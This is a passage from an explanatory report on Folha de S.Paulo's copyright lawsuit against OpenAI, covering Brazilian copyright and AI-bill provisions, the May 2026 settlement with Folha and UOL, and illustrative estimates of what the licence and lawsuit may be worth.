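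The STJ's summary of its own case law, *Direito Autoral* (2025), distinguishes the two statutes by purpose, with Law 9,279 covering the commercial interests of trade and industry and Law 9,610 covering creative works. Folha could argue from this that a gap in copyright does not excuse dishonest trading, while OpenAI could argue that news articles belong under the copyright act, with all its limits.

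The claim would probably have failed if OpenAI had done no more than summarise articles. If its system had regularly turned subscriber-only articles into answers that replaced the originals on the day they were published, a judge could have found this unfair even if no sentence was copied. Summaries of freely available pages, with links, would have carried much less legal risk.

Winning on this basis might also have made it easier for Folha to recover damages. Article 210 sets lost profits at whichever of three amounts most favours the injured party: the profit the plaintiff would have made, the profit the defendant did make, or the fee the defendant would have paid for a licence. Folha has published no figures for lost subscribers, so the third would have been useful if the court was willing to apply it to news articles. Licences signed by other publishers could then have helped set the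 price.

### Destroying a model under Article 106

Folha sought other remedies besides money. Article 106 of the copyright act lets a court order the destruction of illegal copies, as well as the "matrices, moulds, negatives" and other items used to commit the infringement. The infringer may also lose machines, equipment and materials, but the court can order them destroyed only if they serve "solely" the unlawful purpose.

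Much therefore depends on which of these a language model resembles. Folha's best argument is that a model able to reproduce its articles is like a mould, because OpenAI can produce further copies from it. To support this, the newspaper would have had to prove that the text came from the model's weights. If ChatGPT had just fetched the page, the model was reproducing text it had been given and was not a mould for that article.

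OpenAI would have argued that the model is equipment, which a court can order destroyed under Article 106 only if it serves solely to infringe copyright. People use the model to write code, translate contracts and plan holidays, so it doesn't meet that condition. The article's alternative, forfeiting the equipment, makes little sense either. A court would be very unlikely to give Folha one of OpenAI's models because some of Folha's articles were in the training data.

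The provision also makes destruction optional, since the judge "may" order it. A judge who accepted the infringement claim could have ordered OpenAI to delete Folha's articles from its data sets, filter them out of ChatGPT's answers and pay damages. Deleting the stored articles fits Article 106 well because they are unauthorised copies. Article 106 would have covered deleting the model only on a generous reading, and a judge had little reason to adopt that reading when less drastic remedies were available.

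### Training outside Brazil

All of this assumes that Brazilian law applied. There is no public record of where OpenAI stored Folha's articles or trained its models on them. If the storage and training took place in the United States, OpenAI could have argued that any infringement did too.

Brazilian courts can hear a case if the defendant must fulfil the obligation in Brazil. Wolters Kluwer suggests that a demand to stop training on material produced in Brazil might qualify, though it is cautious about enforcement. The argument is a little strained, because OpenAI would have to stop the training wherever its computers are. Article 21 of the code of civil procedure provides a better basis, because it also covers claims based on acts or events in Brazil. If ChatGPT displays a Folha article to a user in São Paulo who asks about the mayor, the communication to the public and any loss of a reader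 happen in São Paulo.

Whether a court can hear the case is a separate question from which country's copyright law governs the training. Under the Berne Convention, the law of the country "where protection is claimed" determines the extent of protection. Branco interprets this to mean that a Brazilian author whose work is used for training abroad has to contest that use abroad. If a judge had agreed, Article 29 might not have applied to OpenAI's data sets, however well its wording fits them. Folha could have answered that it was claiming protection in Brazil, for articles taken from a Brazilian newspaper and used in a product sold to Brazilians. Branco's interpretation is closer to how copyright usually works, since each country regulates copying within its own territory.

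As a result, the wording of the act could have supported Folha's claim about training better than its claims about ChatGPT's answers. But geography could have weakened the training claim, and it wasn't a problem for the claims about answers.

Some remedies would have been easier to enforce than others. Brazilian courts can fine a company daily until it obeys, and OpenAI could not easily have ignored such a fine because it has paying customers in Brazil and submits documents to the country's electoral court. On 3 November 2026, more than five months after the settlement, a São Paulo court barred Meta from using journalism without authorisation. Meta had required publishers to let it use their content for AI if they wanted to keep using its social networks. According to GDA's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego*, an article from O Globo, the court set a fine of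 R$1 million a day, up to R$100 million. The order shows that a São Paulo court was willing to restrict an American company's use of news for AI before a final judgment, but not that it could have inspected or erased anything in an American data centre.

Folha would probably have needed an American court to enforce a Brazilian judgment against OpenAI in the United States. State laws there generally make it fairly simple to enforce a foreign judgment for a sum of money, but they exclude fines and don't cover orders to do something, such as deleting a model. Damages would therefore have been the easiest remedy to enforce, and deletion of the model the hardest.

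### The AI bill

While the suit was pending, Congress was considering PL 2338/2023, a bill that would have settled some of these questions for the future. It would regulate AI systems according to their risk and includes a section on copyright. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026), a submission to the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces that section as the Senate passed it.

Under Article 65 of the bill, anyone who uses protected content to train or develop an AI system, or to mine data for one, would have to pay the rightsholders. Rightsholders could negotiate directly or collectively, or allow the use for free. The payment would have to be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the size of the AI company and how far the system's output competes with the original content. A small startup would presumably pay less than OpenAI for the same articles.

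Rightsholders would qualify for payment only if they live or are based in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Folha would qualify, but The New York Times might not, since the United States has no similar right to payment.

The bill defines development as everything from data mining to the "application" of AI systems. It doesn't mention retrieval, but the definition probably covers it, because a system that fetches an article to answer a question applies the model to that article.

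| Example | Would payment be due under the Senate's text? |
|---|---|
| A company trains a commercial chatbot on Folha's articles | Yes |
| The chatbot fetches a Folha article to answer a question | Probably, as "application" |
| A university mines articles that it accessed lawfully, for non-commercial research | No, if it copies only what it needs and doesn't compete with the newspaper |
| A research institute controlled by a company that supplies AI systems does the same | Yes, because the research exemption excludes it |
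| A company uses AI to find pirated copies of articles | No, if it meets the conditions of the research exemption |

Public archives, museums and libraries would have the same exemption as universities. AI developers would have to publish a summary of the protected content they had used, subject to trade secrets. This could help publishers like Folha, which had to infer what was in the training data from server logs and a list on GitHub.

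The bill might leave publishers worse off in one respect. Article 29 of the current act requires permission before any use. The bill would instead let rightsholders prohibit the use of their content outside the exempt cases, which suggests that an AI company could use the content and pay for it unless the rightsholder objected. A publisher that objected only after training could still claim damages.

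Branco also argued at the hearing that a duty to pay might push training into countries that don't require payment, leaving Brazil with neither the payments nor the industry. He said licence fees might keep startups out of the market while large companies could afford them. He added that the money would go to the rights holder, who may not be the journalist who wrote the article.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in April 2025 with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its agreement with Folha, Ribeiro was still drafting his report, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). In July, Gandelman warned that deputies were discussing whether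 to delete all or part of the copyright section. Congress put off the vote that month until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

The Meta order gave the bill some momentum in November. Ribeiro promised that his version would explicitly state the duty to pay at every stage, including training. But the bill was still stuck in the Chamber on 23 November, according to Leitão's (2026) column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, which blames deputies allied with the technology companies. Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, so it is very unlikely to have become law by early December 2026.

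### The bill and the decision to settle

Neither side has publicly linked the settlement to the bill, so any connection between them is an inference. OpenAI had a political reason to avoid a judgment. If a court had ruled that training requires permission under the existing act, supporters of payment could have told deputies that the bill only restated what the law already required. The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, said that the Meta decision would influence the debate in Congress. A ruling for Folha could have done so several months earlier.

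OpenAI also risked little by signing a contract before any change in the law. The bill would allow direct deals between AI companies and rightsholders, so an agreement with Folha could probably continue if the bill passed. If the bill failed, OpenAI would have paid for content it believed it could use for free, but it would have ended a lawsuit it might have lost.

The bill was most useful to Folha as a threat in negotiations. A legal right to payment would have strengthened its position, which was a reason to wait if a vote was coming soon. But by May 2026 the special committee had held the bill for more than a year without producing a report. The duty to pay might also not have applied to articles that OpenAI had already used, so even a quick vote might have left Folha arguing about Article 29 and where the training took place.

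## The agreement of May 2026

On 25 May 2026, OpenAI announced a "strategic content partnership" with Grupo Folha and Grupo UOL, its first with any media company in Brazil. The announcement did not mention Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was then nine months old. LatAm Journalism Review reported that the deal ended the lawsuit. Folha de S.Paulo confirmed this in November in an article about another publisher's claim, *Editora L&PM vai à Justiça contra OpenAI por suposta violação de direitos* (2026).

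### Summaries, links and software

Under the agreement, Folha and UOL supply their news in real time, and ChatGPT shows summaries based on their reporting. The summaries became available to ChatGPT users worldwide on the day of the announcement. OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

OpenAI was less definite about attribution and links. It wrote that it aims to bring journalism into ChatGPT in ways that emphasise both. This describes its work with publishers in general and does not promise a link in every answer. LatAm Journalism Review reported without qualification that the summaries would link to the original articles. Neither gave a maximum length for the summaries. In the invented case of the 31 buses, the announced terms would allow three sentences and a link, or three paragraphs detailed enough that readers had no reason to open the article.

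The agreement may change very little for a user who asks about the mayor of Santa Rita do Vale. ChatGPT could already search the web, summarise a Folha article and link to it. OpenAI now has the publisher's permission and can get the article directly from Folha instead of sending a crawler to find it. That should make answers about the day's news more current. Neither side has said whether the publishers can see how often ChatGPT uses each article.

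In return, the publishers get access to three OpenAI products: Codex, an agent that writes software; ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations; and the API, which lets companies build OpenAI's models into their own programs. OpenAI suggested that Folha and UOL could use them to support their journalism, develop features for readers and improve internal work. Any company can buy these products, so the value of this term depends on whether the publishers get them free or at a discount, which OpenAI did not say. According to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), a running list of lawsuits and licences kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, deals between publishers and AI companies commonly combine the use of articles in chatbot answers with access to the AI company's technology.

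OpenAI called Brazil one of ChatGPT's largest markets, with more than 50 million monthly users and around 140 million messages a day. If each user is one person, that is roughly one Brazilian in four, sending just under three messages a day on average. But those messages cover all uses of ChatGPT, including homework and computer code, and OpenAI gave no figure for questions about news. The worldwide total of 900 million weekly users is an even poorer guide to the publishers' likely audience. Brazil's 50 million would be only about 6% of that total even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, and most people elsewhere rarely ask about Brazilian news.

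### The stated reasons

Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, said the company wanted to give more useful, timely and locally relevant answers. Folha's co-chief executive, Carlos Ponce de Leon, said the newspaper wanted to help shape the future of the news industry and expand the reach of its journalism. Its editor-in-chief, Sérgio Dávila, saw OpenAI's interest as a sign of how important professional journalism is.

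UOL's chief executive, Paulo Samia, argued that AI platforms benefit from reliable sources and so naturally work with the companies that produce them. Its content director, Murilo Garavello, wanted UOL's journalism in every environment Brazilians use.

Garavello's reason applies better to UOL than to Folha, because a largely free portal has less to lose when its reporting spreads than a newspaper that sells subscriptions. In 2025 Folha had complained that ChatGPT was taking away its audience, but Ponce de Leon was now presenting ChatGPT as a way to gain one. These claims can both be true if payment and links make up for the readers who never open the article, but none of the five executives mentioned payment in the statements OpenAI published.

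### UOL's role and the date

UOL joined the agreement although only Folha had sued. OpenAI had a practical reason to include UOL. The GitHub list that Folha used as evidence named the whole UOL domain, so a settlement with Folha alone would have left UOL free to bring a similar claim over its own articles. Neither company has said whether UOL gave up any such claim when it signed. Folha and UOL may have signed separate contracts, since OpenAI announced a single partnership but LatAm Journalism Review's headline refers to "deals".

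Folha settled in May, though Press Gazette's lawsuit tracker could suggest it was June. At the end of May, the tracker still listed "Folha vs OpenAI" among the current lawsuits, in a version that already included a suit CNN had filed on 29 May. By 8 June, the Folha settlement was in the tracker's headline. Press Gazette had simply taken time to update the page, as it had with the original lawsuit, whose entry is dated 29 August 2025, nine days after Folha filed.

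The parties probably signed before 25 May, because the summaries became available that day and the companies would have needed time to prepare. The court may have closed the case later. Neither date is public.

### Whether the agreement covers training

The uses of articles that OpenAI announced all involve retrieval: current reporting, summaries and links. OpenAI did not mention training. Three days later, however, Christofoletti (2026) described the deal as one to supply journalism for training AI models, in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?*, published by the Brazilian media criticism site Observatório da Imprensa.

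Folha's wording fits both descriptions. The headline of its May report was *Folha e UOL assinam acordo inédito no Brasil com OpenAI para alimentar o ChatGPT* ("Folha and UOL sign first-of-its-kind deal in Brazil with OpenAI to feed ChatGPT"). "Feed" could mean supplying current news for search answers or supplying articles for training. In its November article, Folha used the same verb for its own agreement and for the refusal of L&PM, a book publisher, to let its catalogue "feed" AI models. L&PM's dispute is about training, so the verb alone can't show that Folha's agreement is limited to retrieval.

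OpenAI had agreed to such a term before. In December 2023 it signed a deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, that covered both training and summaries with links, as Fortune (2023) reported. This makes Christofoletti's description plausible, but it also makes OpenAI's silence in 2026 harder to interpret. If the Folha contract includes training, OpenAI could have announced it as openly as it did with Axel Springer. But The New York Times sued OpenAI two weeks after the Axel Springer deal, and OpenAI has since argued in court that it needs no licence to train on news articles. Announcing that it had bought a licence from Folha would have helped the publishers suing it.

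The contract might permit training, prohibit it or not mention it. If it does not mention training, Folha would have the better position under Brazilian law. Article 4 of the copyright act requires courts to interpret copyright contracts restrictively, and Article 31 treats each kind of use as independent, so permission for one does not extend to another. A licence to summarise the bus story would therefore not include a licence to train on it. This assumes Brazilian law governs the contract, but the parties may have chosen another country's law.

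Future training is also a separate question from the training that Folha sued over. Folha could have promised never to sue over OpenAI's existing models and still not have given OpenAI the right to train new ones on articles published in 2027. The reverse is less likely, because OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for future training while it could still be sued over past training.

It is unclear whether the agreement covers training. Christofoletti's description is fairly weak evidence that it does, since people often use "training" loosely for any supply of text to an AI company. OpenAI's silence is also weak evidence that it does not, because the company has reasons to avoid the subject. A clear statement from any of the three companies would settle the question. Folha's robots.txt file would not settle it, because OpenAI could receive articles for training through a direct feed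 while the newspaper continued to refuse GPTBot.

### Terms that are still private

The parties have not disclosed the price or length of the agreement. OpenAI's permission to use new articles presumably ends with the contract, and Folha could then negotiate again or sue over anything OpenAI collected afterwards. News Corp's deal with OpenAI runs for five years, according to Press Gazette, but nothing indicates that Folha's does.

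No exclusivity terms are publicly known. Folha and UOL might have agreed not to license their news to OpenAI's competitors, or OpenAI might have agreed not to sign with other Brazilian publishers. OpenAI called this its "first" media partnership in Brazil, which does not rule out others.

Even without an exclusivity clause, other Brazilian newspapers may find it hard to get the same terms. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of* observed that OpenAI seemed to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Press Gazette's list partly supports this. It includes one publisher each in France (Le Monde), Germany (Axel Springer) and Spain (Prisa Media), but it also includes the Financial Times, the Guardian and Future in Britain, and about a dozen publishers in the United States. The pattern seems to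 hold mainly outside the English-speaking countries, so it may apply to Brazil.

It is also unclear which articles the agreement covers. "Real-time news" suggests new reporting, and OpenAI did not mention archives. The deal may still include Folha's digitised archive, which goes back to 1921 and would be useful for training and for answering questions about Brazilian history.

The treatment of subscriber-only articles matters more to Folha's daily business. If Folha supplies them in full, ChatGPT can summarise them, and users may get most of what subscribers pay for. If Folha supplies only free articles, or only headlines and first paragraphs, it better protects its subscription business, but ChatGPT's answers will be poorer. Folha could also set different rules for different articles, such as holding back its investigations for a few days. OpenAI promised access to "high-quality journalism",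 which could describe any of these arrangements.

Neither side has explained what happens when ChatGPT gets a story wrong. US News & World Report and Encyclopedia Britannica have both accused ChatGPT of attributing false information to them, according to Press Gazette, and Folha's name will presumably now appear in more answers. If ChatGPT told users that Folha had reported 310 missing buses instead of 31, the newspaper would want a quick correction, but it is unclear whether the contract entitles it to one.

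### Folha's demands and the known terms

The table compares the agreement with Folha's demands in court and its main complaints about OpenAI's conduct. "Met" means the announced terms address the point, and "dropped" means Folha ended the suit with no sign that it had obtained what it sought on that point.

| Demand or complaint in 2025 | What is known about the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
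| Stop collecting and using articles without permission and payment | OpenAI has permission to use them for summaries, under a commercial deal | Met for summaries; unknown for training |
| Issue an immediate injunction | The suit ended without any publicly known order | Dropped |
| Pay compensation for past use | The financial terms are private | Unknown |
| Destroy the models built with Folha's articles | ChatGPT stayed in service, and no party announced a deletion | Dropped |
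| ChatGPT gave exact passages without a link | Summaries come with links, but nobody has mentioned exact passages | Met for links; unknown for passages |
| OpenAI bypassed the paywall and instructions to bots | No party has announced rules for crawlers or subscriber-only articles | Unknown |
| Summaries gave readers the news without a visit to Folha | The agreement permits summaries | Dropped |

In its first demand, Folha asked the court to stop OpenAI from using its articles "without authorisation or payment", in Press Gazette's words. A licence would satisfy that demand as well as a ban would. Folha had apparently been trying to negotiate a licence in 2024, before the talks stalled, so it may have seen the lawsuit partly as a way to get OpenAI to negotiate again.

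Folha probably lost little by dropping its request that the models be destroyed. A Brazilian court was unlikely to grant it, and a newspaper that wants its reporting to appear in ChatGPT has no reason to want the model behind it destroyed.

The concession on summaries is more significant, because Folha had called such summaries unfair competition and has now authorised OpenAI to produce them. The links may bring some readers back, but the summaries could still reduce Folha's traffic. Folha has accepted that risk in exchange for money and whatever else the contract provides.

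Compensation for past use is the hardest item to judge. The parties could have agreed a separate sum for it, included it in the licence fee or left it out. Even Folha's published accounts might not show which, because a company can record one payment without dividing it between old articles and new ones. OpenAI had reason to prefer a single fee for future services, since a separate payment for past use could look like an admission that it had owed Folha money.

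### The legal effect of the settlement

Brazil's civil code allows parties to end a lawsuit through mutual concessions. Under Article 844, a settlement can benefit or harm only those who take part in it. The agreement therefore gives Folha and UOL rights against OpenAI, and OpenAI rights against them, but it does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

Parties who settle can ask the judge to approve the agreement, which closes the case with the force of a judgment even though the judge has not decided who was right. Folha could not then bring the same claim again, but it could ask the court to enforce the terms if OpenAI broke them, without starting a new lawsuit. Folha could instead have withdrawn the suit. That would have required OpenAI's consent, because OpenAI had already filed its defence, and in principle would have left Folha free to sue again over the same facts.

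OpenAI is unlikely to have signed without protection against a second lawsuit, so either the judge approved a settlement or Folha promised in the contract not to sue again. The public accounts do not show which. If the parties submitted their terms for approval, the document is probably in the same sealed file as the complaint and the defence.

The settlement sets no precedent, because no judge publicly ruled on the main questions. A first judgment in São Paulo would not have bound other judges either, but they could have followed its reasoning. The losing side would probably have appealed, and the case might have reached the Superior Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the copyright act would have carried far more weight.

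Other claimants can still use the agreement as evidence, and L&PM cited it in a court filing against OpenAI in October. The agreement shows that OpenAI was willing to make a commercial deal for Brazilian journalism, which helps a publisher argue that a market for licences exists. But companies also settle claims they expect to win, to save costs or avoid a small risk of a very bad result, so the agreement does not show that OpenAI was legally required to pay.

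The agreement also doesn't stop Folha from making similar claims against other companies. When Folha announced its lawsuit against Perplexity in August, it again complained of improper and unpaid use of its content, according to Meio & Mensagem. Perplexity can't rely on permission Folha gave to OpenAI.

Folha could give OpenAI permission only for work that it owned or had the right to sublicense. The newspaper may not own the rights in every signed article, and it also publishes material from outside suppliers, such as photographs from Reuters. If a columnist had kept the rights to their columns, the agreement would not prevent them from suing OpenAI over those columns.

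## What the agreement may be worth, and to whom

OpenAI, Folha and UOL have not disclosed the price of their agreement. Outsiders can estimate it only roughly, either from what other publishers reportedly receive or from the value of what Folha gave up by ending the lawsuit.

### Prices of other licences

The lowest figure in Press Gazette's list of reported prices dates from 2024. OpenAI was then reportedly offering some publishers $1 million to $5 million a year, but the largest publishers soon got much more.

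| Publisher and AI company | Date of deal or report | Reported price | Use covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several publishers, OpenAI | 2024 | $1 million to $5 million a year (offers) | Training |
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million across five years | Current and archived articles |
| The New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Summaries, short excerpts and training |
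| Reach, Amazon | March 2026 | Depends on usage | Amazon's Nova model and answers from its Alexa assistant |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles from US and UK titles |

Some AI companies share out a fixed sum instead. In October 2025, Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers, to be divided based on how often its browser's users and AI agent draw on their articles, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Lawsuit or License?* (2025).

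None of these figures gives Folha's price. News Corp owns *The Wall Street Journal* and major newspapers in Britain and Australia, so it is a poor comparison for one Brazilian newspaper and a portal. Its articles are also in English, so ChatGPT can use them to answer questions from a much larger share of its users. The 2024 offers are closer in scale, but they are old and concerned training, which the Folha agreement may not cover.

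The News Corp total reportedly includes credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash. Folha and UOL also get access to OpenAI's products, so a reported value for their deal could include software they might not otherwise have bought. Unlike News Corp, Folha was suing OpenAI when it signed, so its fee may include payment for dropping the case.

Even the 2024 offers would be significant for Folha, whose digital subscription has a list price of R$218.52 a year. At an assumed exchange rate of R$5 to the dollar, $1 million equals about 23,000 annual subscriptions, and $5 million about 114,000. Folha would also avoid the cost of recruiting and billing those subscribers, although it has to share the money with UOL in an unknown proportion.

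### What the lawsuit might have been worth

The alternative to a licence was to continue the lawsuit. As an invented example, suppose Folha had a 40% chance of winning $20 million in four years and had to pay $2 million in costs now. Suppose also that it used a 10% discount rate, meaning that $1.10 next year was worth $1 now.

The average result, counting the chance of getting nothing, is 0.40 × $20 million = $8 million. Discounting it over four years gives the value today:

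$8 million ÷ 1.10⁴ = $8 million ÷ 1.4641 = $5.46 million

After subtracting the $2 million in costs, the suit is worth $3.46 million, or about $3.5 million.

To compare this with a four-year licence, Folha would need to discount each annual payment as well. If OpenAI pays at the end of each year, a licence fee of $1 a year is worth:

1/1.10 + 1/1.10² + 1/1.10³ + 1/1.10⁴ = $3.17

Dividing $3.46 million by 3.17 gives about $1.1 million a year. On these assumptions, Folha should prefer any higher fee to continuing the suit.

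The result depends heavily on the chance of winning:

| Chance of winning $20 million | Value of the suit today | Equivalent licence fee per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
| 30% | $2.1 million | $0.7 million |
| 40% | $3.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 60% | $6.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 80% | $8.9 million | $2.8 million |

Below about 15%, the suit isn't worth its costs. A publisher could still threaten to continue, but OpenAI would have less reason to believe the threat.

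Two features of Brazilian procedure would change these numbers. The losing side normally pays the winner's lawyers between 10% and 20% of the amount at stake. If Folha had a 60% chance of losing and would then owe $2 million, the suit would be worth about $0.8 million less today. But Brazilian courts also add interest and an inflation adjustment to damages. If these additions fully offset the 10% discount rate, the suit would be worth $6 million, equivalent to a fee of $1.9 million a year.

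The calculation also treats the licence fee as pure gain, although Folha may lose some readers because the licence lets ChatGPT summarise its reporting. It leaves out the possibility that Folha could have won damages for past use and then sold OpenAI a licence for the future. For both reasons, Folha should have asked for more than $1.1 million a year. A publisher that needed cash, or could not afford to lose the $2 million, might reasonably have accepted less.

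### What OpenAI stood to lose

OpenAI would expect to pay $5.46 million in damages, in today's money, plus its own costs. If those were also $2 million, it should be willing to pay up to $7.46 million to end the suit, or about $2.4 million a year for four years. Any annual fee between $1.1 million and $2.4 million would then leave both sides better off than continuing the suit.

Folha's request to have models destroyed raises OpenAI's upper limit. A 1 in 200 chance of losing $500 million four years from now is equivalent to losing about $1.7 million today. That would bring the limit to roughly $2.9 million a year.

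Precedent could matter more than either. Suppose a judgment for Folha would have led other Brazilian publishers to bring claims that cost OpenAI another $50 million, also in four years. A 40% chance of that has an expected cost of $13.7 million today, more than all of OpenAI's other expected losses in the example combined. Settling with Folha could reduce that risk but not remove it. Another publisher could still sue and win the same ruling, but the ruling might come later, and other Brazilian publishers might not have Folha's money or evidence.

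Folha could not collect that $13.7 million by winning, because most of it would go to its competitors. It could only use the threat of a win to negotiate a higher fee. This gives a publisher in Folha's position a good reason to settle even when a judgment would be worth more to the press as a whole.

With these numbers, the possible fees overlap with the $1 million to $5 million that OpenAI was offering in 2024. The overlap is not evidence of what Folha received, because the award used here is invented and a different one would have moved the whole range.

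### What the links may be worth

Folha's co-chief executive, Carlos Ponce de Leon, emphasised reach when he announced the deal, so its value to the newspaper also depends on whether ChatGPT sends readers to Folha.

Surveys and browsing data differ considerably on how often people click. In a Reuters Institute survey, a third of users said they consistently click source links in AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never do. People may overestimate how often they check sources, though, and someone who clicks "consistently" may still skip most links.

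The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). They clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them more often for questions that need only a short answer. ChatGPT users may also behave differently from people using a search engine.

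Another set of invented figures illustrates how much this could matter. ChatGPT handles around 140 million messages a day in Brazil. Suppose 2% of them ask about the news and a tenth of the answers to those questions draw on Folha or UOL. That makes 280,000 such answers a day, or about 102 million a year. A fee of $1.1 million a year would come to about one cent per answer.

If users followed the link in 1% of those answers, the publishers would get about a million visits a year. At $5 of advertising revenue per thousand visits, those visits would earn about $5,000. Ten times as many clicks would earn about $50,000. Advertising next to the linked articles would be a very small part of the deal's value.

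Subscriptions could matter more than advertising. A reader who subscribes after following a link pays Folha about $44 a year at list price, as much as the advertising from almost 9,000 visits. Folha loses the same amount when a subscriber cancels because ChatGPT's summaries are good enough. A fee of $1.1 million would cover the loss of about 25,000 subscribers, if Folha kept all of it. So the agreement would probably be profitable for Folha unless it caused many cancellations, which the company is well placed to notice.

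UOL depends more on page views, and a small rise in visits from ChatGPT would not make up for a general decline in visits from search engines.

### Whether ChatGPT credits the right publisher

A link is useful to Folha only if it leads to the right article. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a study for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. They took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

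A licence did not guarantee a correct citation. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, had a partnership with OpenAI, and the newspaper allowed OpenAI's search crawler to visit its site. ChatGPT still correctly identified only one of the ten *Chronicle* excerpts, and it gave no web address for that one.

Ten excerpts from one newspaper are a very small sample. The task was also unusual, since most people ask about an event rather than paste in a passage to find out who wrote it. ChatGPT's search has changed a lot since early 2025, so the error rate is probably a poor guide to the version that uses Folha's articles. The study does show that a publisher can sign a contract and still be cited inaccurately.

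*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used more ordinary questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of them. The study did not compare licensed publishers with unlicensed ones.

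Folha should do somewhat better now if OpenAI receives its articles through a feed. Each article would arrive with its correct headline, date and address, so ChatGPT would not have to work out which of several copies on the web is the original. But it could still combine Folha's article with another newspaper's and credit the wrong one for a particular fact. To test whether the agreement helps, a researcher could ask ChatGPT about stories covered by both Folha and a newspaper that has no agreement with OpenAI, and compare how often it links to each.

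### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI now also competes with Folha and UOL for advertising. *De prefeitura à hospital* (Sacchitiello, 2026) reports that OpenAI formally launched its business arm in Brazil in August 2026 and had already begun selling advertising there. Brazilian newspapers receive only 1.4% of the country's advertising spending, so even a modest shift towards ChatGPT could hurt them. UOL's portal is probably more exposed, because it sells mass digital advertising.

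Advertising sales also affect what a fair licence fee would be. When OpenAI earned money in Brazil mainly from subscriptions, it was hard to say how much any one answer contributed to revenue. If it shows an advertisement beside an answer based on Folha's reporting, the revenue from that answer is easier to count, and the newspaper can argue for a share of it.

ProRata, a smaller company that makes an AI search tool for publishers' websites, already gives half of the tool's advertising revenue to the publishers whose articles it used, according to the Reuters Institute. Nothing public indicates that Folha and UOL get a share of OpenAI's advertising revenue. If they agreed in May to a flat fee alone, OpenAI would keep all the income from any growth in ChatGPT's advertising until the contract ended.

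### Why OpenAI chose Folha and UOL

Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for more than a decade and now sits on an advisory board at the European publisher Mediahuis, observed that OpenAI tends to sign one large publisher per country. The pattern holds mainly outside English-speaking countries.

Brazil only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI announced a single partnership, but with two groups that have separate newsrooms. Folha is also not clearly the country's largest publisher. Grupo Globo, which owns the main television network and the newspaper *O Globo*, is a much larger media company and would have been the more obvious choice if OpenAI had simply wanted the largest.

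The lawsuit is a simpler explanation for the choice of Folha. OpenAI had to deal with Folha anyway, and a licence let it end the dispute and get current Brazilian news at the same time. The timing also supports this explanation, because OpenAI had apparently almost stopped signing publishers when it signed Folha and UOL. In December 2025, CJR counted nearly 20 media groups with OpenAI licences, the newest dating from April of that year. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) still put the total at around 20 in October 2026.

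The lawsuit can't be the only reason OpenAI licensed Folha's journalism, since many publishers have sued the company without getting a licence. Brazil is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and OpenAI had few ways to get a steady supply of professional news in Portuguese. General elections were also due in October 2026, which made reliable current news more useful to the company that year.

OpenAI has also shown a preference for material it can't easily find elsewhere. The British parenting forum Mumsnet proposed a licence to OpenAI. According to a statement to users by Mumsnet's founder, quoted by Press Gazette, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in data sets that were not easily accessible online. Folha's subscriber-only reporting and long archive may fit that description, although neither is known to be part of the deal.

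Other AI companies choose partners differently. Google included Folha in a trial of AI-written article overviews on Google News in December 2025, while Folha was suing OpenAI. It also arranged for Folha's competitor *O Estado de S. Paulo* to supply current information to its Gemini app. Press Gazette says that Google's deals are believed to involve cash payments but are not licences. Because *O Estado* found another buyer for its news, OpenAI's choice of Folha is less likely to have shut other Brazilian publishers out of the market completely.

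If OpenAI does prefer one partner per country, publishers have a reason to sign before their competitors do, even on poor terms. Ponsford (2026), in *The prisoner's dilemma*, describes similar pressure in Britain, where Google has offered most major news publishers confidential AI deals. In the dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. A source who advises major publishers on AI called Google's approach "divide and rule", because a publisher that refuses sees its competitor take the money and what little traffic there is.

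The comparison works less well for OpenAI in Brazil. Google made offers to most of the large British publishers, so each had a choice. If OpenAI wanted only one Brazilian deal, the other publishers there may never have received an offer. Folha's signature could still have weakened their bargaining position, because ChatGPT can now answer many questions about Brazilian news without their articles. Danish publishers have tried to avoid this problem by bargaining as a group, and they have no deal with OpenAI.

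### Brazilian reactions and the journalists' share

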